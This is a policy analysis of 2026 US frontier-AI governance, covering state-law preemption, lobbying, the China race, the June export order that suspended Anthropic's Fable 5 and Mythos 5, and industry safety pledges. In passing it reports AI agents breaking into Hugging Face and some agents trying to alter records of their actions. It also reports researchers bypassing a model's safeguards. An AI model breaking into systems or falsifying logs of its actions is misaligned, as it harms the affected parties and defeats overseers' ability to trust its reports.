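ARI, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, worries that the clause could also override laws that protect patients and consumers. The wording on incident reports gives this concern some support because it refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophes. A state that wanted the maker of a diagnostic system to report dangerous errors might have to require reports from hospitals instead. However, a court could read the clause more narrowly because its heading refers to frontier AI.

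The July clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft but never expires, so states would regain their powers only if Congress passed another law. Under the June draft, Congress would have had to revisit the arrangement after three years.

### Anthropic's draft and the late-2026 bills

In September, John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would override state AI laws and require developers to guard against catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They had not published the bill's text when talks stalled later that month.

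In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). In October, Politico published the company's own confidential bill, which it had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not state laws on child safety and civil rights.

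Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found that Anthropic's draft bill would preempt the same three state laws as the FRONTIER Act, but would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that a dangerous model might become harder to stop than it is today, because the federal power to block models would be narrow.

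Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also compared preemption of AI safety laws to federal control of nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. These are useful precedents, but in both cases a federal agency must approve the plant or device before use. Anthropic's draft requires no such approval, so the comparison supports preemption only alongside much stronger federal rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on December 7 that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task.

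The newest bills, including Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would leave stronger state laws in place. This removes state officials' main objection but denies many Republicans what they want in return for their votes. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the Democrats' midterm victory, although the new Congress could still adopt a federal standard.

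### What 50 sets of rules would cost

The case for preemption rests largely on the cost of complying with many different state laws. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, but they enacted only about a tenth as many measures, and most of those dealt with subjects other than frontier safety, such as deepfakes. Only three states have comprehensive frontier-safety laws, and these overlap heavily. For example, a company that reports every incident within 24 hours would meet both California's and New York's deadlines.

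The cost of complying with state AI laws depends heavily on how many there are, as a rough calculation shows. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's highest tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI development. If each state law cost it $10 million a year in staff, lawyers and auditors, which is a generous estimate, three laws would add about 1% to that spending. Fifty laws with no overlap would add 15%, which would be a serious burden. The cost argument for overriding state laws is therefore weak for the laws that exist now, but stronger if many more states are expected to pass their own.

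State AI laws may diverge. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. If several states adopted different schedules and standards for evaluators, developers would have to pay for overlapping assessments that might add little safety.

Smaller companies have more reason to complain. Trahan's office notes that California's training-data law has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers have to comply too. Yet the July clause would probably leave that law in place while overriding frontier laws whose strictest duties fall on companies that can easily afford lawyers.

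### Whether states fill the gap

Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that state lawmakers have been a "backstop" for holding technology companies accountable while Congress has stalled. The history of data breach laws supports this. In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. By 2018 every state had a similar law, but Congress never passed a general requirement. National companies complained about the differences among state laws but managed to comply.

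The state frontier laws fill only part of the gap. They mainly require developers to disclose information and follow their own safety plans, and neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires official approval before release. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but its duty to report a loss of control applies only if the incident causes death or bodily injury. Its provision on models that deceive their developers might have applied, since some agents had tried to alter records of their actions. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any loss of control, even if no one is hurt.

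States also lack some of the federal government's tools. They cannot use export controls to keep a model from foreign buyers or order the NSA to run classified tests, and their officials have no right to see what CAISI learns under its agreements with developers.

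## Industry influence, competition with China and the case for restraint

Three states have passed frontier-safety laws, so such laws are politically possible. Slow procedure and the fight over preemption explain part of the federal delay. Other explanations are that AI companies blocked federal rules, that leaders feared losing to China, or that leaders thought early rules would do more harm than good. These explanations overlap because the industry often cites the threat from China when arguing against regulation.

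### Lobbying in 2025 and 2026

Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending. Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying of all kinds, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). AI companies' opponents also hired lobbyists. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year.

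Lobbying spending rose again in 2026. Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

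These totals are weak evidence that lobbying stopped regulation. Companies have to disclose the subjects they lobby on but not which side they take. OpenAI's subjects in the second quarter included copyright, cloud computing and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Lobbying also tends to increase when Congress considers new rules, so the growth may be a response to the bills as well as a cause of their failure.

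One of the two main AI political networks campaigned for stronger rules in the 2026 elections, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

### Campaign money in the midterms

Both networks work through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors.

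Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The biggest fight was a June Democratic primary for a New York City House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

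The networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

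A super PAC can influence legislators who fear becoming its next target, even if it loses races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that this fear gave the cryptocurrency industry much of its leverage in Congress, and that the industry's losses in 2026 have reduced the fear. The AI super PAC Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's methods, so its own losses may have had a similar effect. The fear is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills it kept legislators from writing.

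Campaign money can explain at most part of the delay. Leading the Future started in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI in that time. Most large AI companies also want federal preemption of state laws but have not got it despite several attempts. They may still have helped stop other bills, since blocking a bill is much easier than passing one.

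Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues more broadly that money shapes AI policy. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms, and argues that earlier donations to President Trump's inauguration brought favorable policies. That is possible, but a president who already disliked regulation might have adopted the same policies without them.

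### The postponed order of May 2026

The clearest evidence of industry influence is the White House's handling of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

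David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, had phoned Trump that morning to warn that the order's voluntary review of new models could become mandatory and would slow American companies in their race with China. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that officials had believed Sacks supported the order.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk and Meta deny that these conversations changed Trump's mind, saying they took place after the decision, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026).

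The industry was divided. OpenAI supported the order, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation," which would mean he already agreed with the callers.

Twelve days later, Trump privately signed almost the same text.

| Provision | May draft | Order signed June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners receive the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
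| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through that director |

Some in the industry had wanted a limit of 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The limit was cut from 90 days to 30, which gave them most of the reduction they wanted. But since developers could decline to give the government any access, the length of the window mattered less than it would under a mandatory system. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who was previously Vice President Vance's counsel, said that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but lost the war.

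The episode suggests that a few people with access to Trump could delay and weaken an order. It is much weaker evidence that companies have prevented a statute, since passing one involves hundreds of legislators.

### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic want

Both companies publicly ask for federal oversight. Amodei called for slower AI development in a September essay, citing the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build more AI. Sam Altman agreed and said the companies would need government help with international coordination, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

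Their specific proposals are milder than these warnings. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would give the government only a narrow power to block a model. OpenAI supported the voluntary May order and was promoting state laws with the White House's approval, Semafor reports. Meanwhile, Brockman was helping to fund a network that wants to override such laws.

In his September posts, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy." These proposals would not do that, because they mostly require practices that both companies already follow to some extent, such as publishing safety frameworks. Compliance would therefore cost less careful rivals more.

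This gives some support to Sacks, who in October 2025 accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering," according to the law firm Jones Walker. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. But a company that sincerely feared its technology would probably propose similar rules, because it would already have adopted the precautions it thought necessary. A better test, on which Anthropic's draft does poorly, is whether a company supports rules that would burden it more than its competitors, such as a broad government power to halt the most advanced models.

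The companies disagree about regulation, so the claim that they collectively blocked federal rules is too simple. The two that most often ask for regulation have mainly proposed rules they could easily accept.

### The race with China

Trump said he postponed the May order because it might get in the way of America's lead over China. This argument depends on how large the lead is, how much safety rules would slow American developers, and whether China would slow down too.

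Trump says the United States is leading "by a lot," while Semafor described the lead in May as "tenuous." The best Chinese models are probably some months behind the best American ones. The larger the lead, the less a short review of new models would threaten it. A 30-day delay would use up a twelfth of a one-year lead but a third of a three-month lead.

Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins," according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). If AI systems soon do most AI research, even a small lead could grow quickly, and a month's delay might matter a great deal. But a serious mistake would also be more dangerous then, because developers would have less time to notice and correct it.

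How much regulation slows AI development depends on the rule. A mandatory 90-day review would delay every release it covered. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, cited by Frazier and Rozenshtein, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, possibly more than CAISI has the staff to review. Disclosure rules need not cause delays. California's law had been in force for ten months when METR reported in November that AI was still improving rapidly. Progress might have been faster without the law, but any slowdown was too small to be obvious.

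Improvised government action can also cause delays. In June, Anthropic took models offline after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it, and the government delayed OpenAI's release of its newest model, according to Axios. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has described the alternative to a formal review process as "opaque and essentially lawless." A clear statute might slow companies less than unpredictable orders do.

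There is little evidence on whether China would restrain itself. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments, which first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, held another dialogue in September 2026. In November, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A country that is behind has an interest in asking the country ahead to slow down, so Xi's call alone is weak evidence of restraint. According to Trump, China agreed in September to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

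There is no public sign that the United States has offered China a verifiable agreement, so nobody can be confident that China would refuse one. The United States also has ways to protect its lead without leaving its own developers unregulated. In November it moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

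Trump cites competition with China so often that it probably affects his decisions. That could explain why he resists anything that might delay a release. It is a much weaker explanation for why developers have no duty to report incidents, because reporting would take them very little time.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for restraint is that the science is unsettled. Nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a frontier model is safe, so a detailed rule could require the wrong tests. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, organizing it around particular uses of AI. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models before they finished the law. Early fears can also be wrong. In 2019 OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model for months because of possible misuse, but that model now looks harmless.

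The counterargument is that uncertainty is a reason to collect information. Developers can report incidents before anyone fully understands what makes a model safe, and the reports would help officials write better rules later. Frazier and Rozenshtein also warn that waiting could lead to "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation after a crisis. The kill-switch bill that followed the Hugging Face attack gives their warning some support.

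Regulation can also protect large companies from competition, because they can more easily afford lawyers and auditors. After Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology vendors, and Google gained market share from smaller vendors. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are meant to avoid this by reserving the heavier duties for larger developers.

However, size thresholds do not prevent officials from favoring some companies. Under the June order, the government helps choose which "trusted partners" get early access to a model, and it uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favor the review, acknowledge that this lets officials pick winners and losers.

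A mandatory delay could cost a large developer far more than paperwork. If a new model would earn $300 million in its first month, a 30-day wait could cost its developer up to that amount, or 30 times the $10 million a year assumed earlier for complying with one state's law. The actual loss would be smaller because some customers would buy a month later. Patients or businesses that could have benefited from the model would also have to wait.

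Officials may also expand a modest program beyond its original purpose. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that open-ended orders could lead to government control over "content-related matters" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). This is a good reason to distrust broad executive discretion, but a narrow statute that companies could enforce in court might reduce it.

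There is therefore a strong case for delaying detailed technical standards and mandatory approval of every model, but only a weak one for delaying requirements to report incidents and disclose severe risks, which cost less and would help resolve the scientific questions.

This reasoning probably does not account for Trump's position. In September he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes other reasons AI appeals to Trump, including data-center construction, a booming stock market and technology executives competing for his attention. His dislike of regulation probably explains the administration's inaction better than lobbying does, though lobbyists and donors have reinforced it.

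### Trump's statements and public opinion

Trump's tone changed several times during the fall. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers he said would not happen. The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that a "STRONG AND SMART" president was the only guardrail AI needed. On September 26, after a summit with Xi, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Yet his White House hosted a voluntary safety accord that month, and in October he created the SI Force.

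Shortly after Republicans lost the midterms, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." A day later, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported that the two leaders wanted to work together on AI safety rules.

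Trump's actions changed less than his words. He has accepted voluntary commitments since June, and he did not promise in any of these remarks to sign a law binding developers.

The public is more worried than the president. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. Some of Trump's allies are worried too. Days before the canceled signing in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in the MAGA movement urged him to require testing of advanced models.

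Polls are less informative about which rules people want. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a federal licensing agency. In one Quinnipiac poll, 91% favored "safety guardrails", a term that Trump also accepts and that could mean anything from a voluntary pledge to a ban. People might also answer differently if a question mentioned a drawback, such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over China.

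Opposition to data centers is easier to interpret. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their local area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life (cited by Campaign Legal Center). On midterm election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits this anger with helping Democrats win. But members of Congress can respond to it without regulating frontier models, as the House did in September when it took up a bill on data centers' electricity costs.

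## Federal oversight without a statute

While Congress has debated, the executive branch has used its existing powers to oversee frontier models. An executive order from June 2026 invites developers to let the government test their most capable models before release, and in September six companies made safety pledges at the White House. Both arrangements are voluntary. But ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, which gave every developer a reason to treat the government's requests as mandatory.

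### How Executive Order 14409 works

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) deals mainly with cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a system for reviewing frontier models, in consultation with several other offices.

The system starts with a classified benchmark that tests what a model can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. The agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." They may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a developer has no right to see them.

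The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model. The NSA could designate a small, efficient model that was very good at hacking, however little computing power its developer had used. The FRONTIER Act could miss such a model because it uses computing power to determine which models it covers.

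The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the first outside organizations receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

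The order also says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Another clause says the order gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government, so a developer that thought officials had kept its model too long or chosen partners unfairly could not sue on the basis of the order.

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer from the FRONTIER Act discussion, plans to give a new model to several banks on October 1 and to the public a month later. It could let the NSA start testing on September 1. If testing revealed a serious danger on September 25, the NSA could ask Larkspur to wait, but the order does not specify what happens if Larkspur refuses.

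The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find a model's dangers. The order provides no new money, and federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could attract hackers. The designation also depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping people make pathogens.

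### The June 12 export order

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

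Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials on another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

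Accounts of June 12 differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license to export either model to any country or to provide it to any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Both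 were offline by 10 p.m.

A rule about foreigners had therefore cut off Americans too, apparently as Lutnick intended. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the models would have to be taken offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and asked for more. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

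Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did to get its models back. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised government testers expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### The government's reasons and the critics' replies

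Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. David Sacks gave a more specific reason, saying that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

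Some officials were already worried before Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

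Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It later tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do the same things. Anthropic had much to gain from this conclusion, but many outside specialists agreed. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

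Other critics suspected that the export order was revenge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026), though the government was expected to contest the ruling. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models.

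Hostility toward Anthropic does not explain the policy well, though it may have made the administration quicker to act. Bessent, who relayed Amazon's warning, had earlier helped to repair relations with Anthropic. Two weeks after the export order, the government also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, to hold back a model.

On the public evidence, the bypass was too minor to justify a worldwide shutdown. The NSA may have had secret evidence of something worse. Even so, the order was a poor match for the danger Lutnick described, which came from military intelligence services in a few countries. It kept the models from Canadians and from some of the engineers who could have helped fix them.

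### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A model like Fable 5 runs on servers that its developer controls. Users send it questions and receive answers, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, stay on the servers. Sending the weights abroad would fairly clearly be an export, but it is much less clear that answering a question from abroad is one.

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. These treat a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. They also let the department impose a license requirement on a company immediately by letter, without a public rulemaking.

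The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the Commerce Department stretched these rules. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. The rule on releases inside the country also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

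The government could respond that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. But if providing object code does not count as a release just because someone could reverse-engineer it, it is hard to see why an ordinary conversation should count as one just because distillation is possible.

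Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. This theory is more promising for the government because users clearly receive the answers. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any type of answer.

The letter has other weaknesses. One regulation it cited covers military intelligence users from specified countries, but the order applied to nearly everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export law. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access, although legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt.

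Experts disagree about how serious these problems are. Rozenshtein, who has since joined Anthropic, found the legal basis at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground." The critics have the better case on ordinary users, but the government's position is much stronger on access to the weights.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington, D.C., on June 23, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing that no statute authorized it.

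Such a case is hard to win because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies. A plaintiff generally has to show that Commerce had no authority at all or violated the Constitution. Commerce also withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which let the government argue there was nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce might issue a similar order again.

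### Why agencies cannot create a licensing system

Trump's June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, which he probably had no power to impose on his own. As Just Security points out, agencies have only the powers that Congress delegates to them, so the order could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing unless it invoked an existing statute or Congress passed a new one.

Agencies once had more room to claim new powers under old laws. For forty years, under the Chevron doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. A court would therefore consider the Commerce Department's view that a conversation with a model is an export, but would give it no special deference.

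The major questions doctrine is another obstacle. Under it, courts expect Congress to have clearly granted any power an agency claims over a matter of great economic and political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation away from coal. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the doctrine as central to the Court's February 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion also relied on the doctrine.

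Deciding which frontier models Americans may use would almost certainly be a major question. No existing power clearly covers it.

| Existing power | What it offers the government | Why it falls short of a licensing system |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Information from companies about industrial capacity, the basis for President Biden's reporting rule | Collecting test results does not include forbidding a release |
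| Export Control Reform Act | Licenses for exports and for releases of technology to foreigners | It does not cover sales to Americans and may not cover hosted models |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Limits on dealings that involve foreign interests, after the president declares an emergency | It protects the exchange of "informational materials" |
| Federal purchasing | A refusal to buy from a developer | The developer can still sell to everyone else |

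The executive branch still has some power to act. Loper Bright lets agencies use discretion that Congress has expressly given them, and courts are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the major questions doctrine does not ordinarily apply in that field. A narrow order to keep a model's weights from foreign military agencies might well survive a court challenge, but a rule requiring every developer to get approval before selling a model to Americans would need a new law.

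### Whether releases now depend on informal approval

The government can sometimes get the effect of a license without the legal power to require one. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8 the administration cleared the model for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

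OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government cut off every customer's access to a competitor's best model in a single day. Even a company confident of winning in court might comply, because a case may take months and a new model's lead over its rivals may not last that long. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, said the export order showed that the voluntary system was "kind of mandatory."

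Officials have also spoken of approving models. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In June the White House pressed Meta to submit its models for review as its competitors did (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

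There is good evidence that two of the summer's most important releases depended on informal government approval, but weaker evidence of a lasting system. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared the government's concerns, and the dispute with Anthropic had unusual personal and political causes.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the administration said it had finished the review framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

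There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Those risks do not justify hiding the timetable, the rules for choosing trusted partners or the way to contest a decision, all of which can be published without revealing the tests.

The largest companies got a preview of the secret framework, while open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Open-source developers need the information most, because they cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. McGuire doubted that the government could allow anyone to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos if it applied the same standard as in June.

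Groups on the left and the right fear political abuse. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the other party. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, warns that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for later administrations. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but a secret process would make such abuse hard to detect.

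Informal approval has some advantages. Officials responded to a new danger within days, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, though the original flaw may not have justified the effort. McGuire credited the administration with recognizing a real problem but objected that it was acting "in a pretty ad hoc way," which leaves developers unable to predict what will trigger the next order.

### The Joint Commitment and the SI Force

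The White House reached a more public agreement on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), to give safety staff enough authority to prevent hacking by their models, to use independent auditors, and to have an independent board committee review their progress. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

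The commitment has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to Duball. He also said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the agreement depends partly on outside audits. Zuckerberg called the commitment a start.

The SI Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, has taken over setting dates for these promises. One vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Another, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon official who, as Rasser recounts, called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the dispute over military use, so Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether the group will treat it fairly.

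The September agreement set no deadlines. The White House published the first ones, which Stan lists, on December 3 after a meeting with the companies.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
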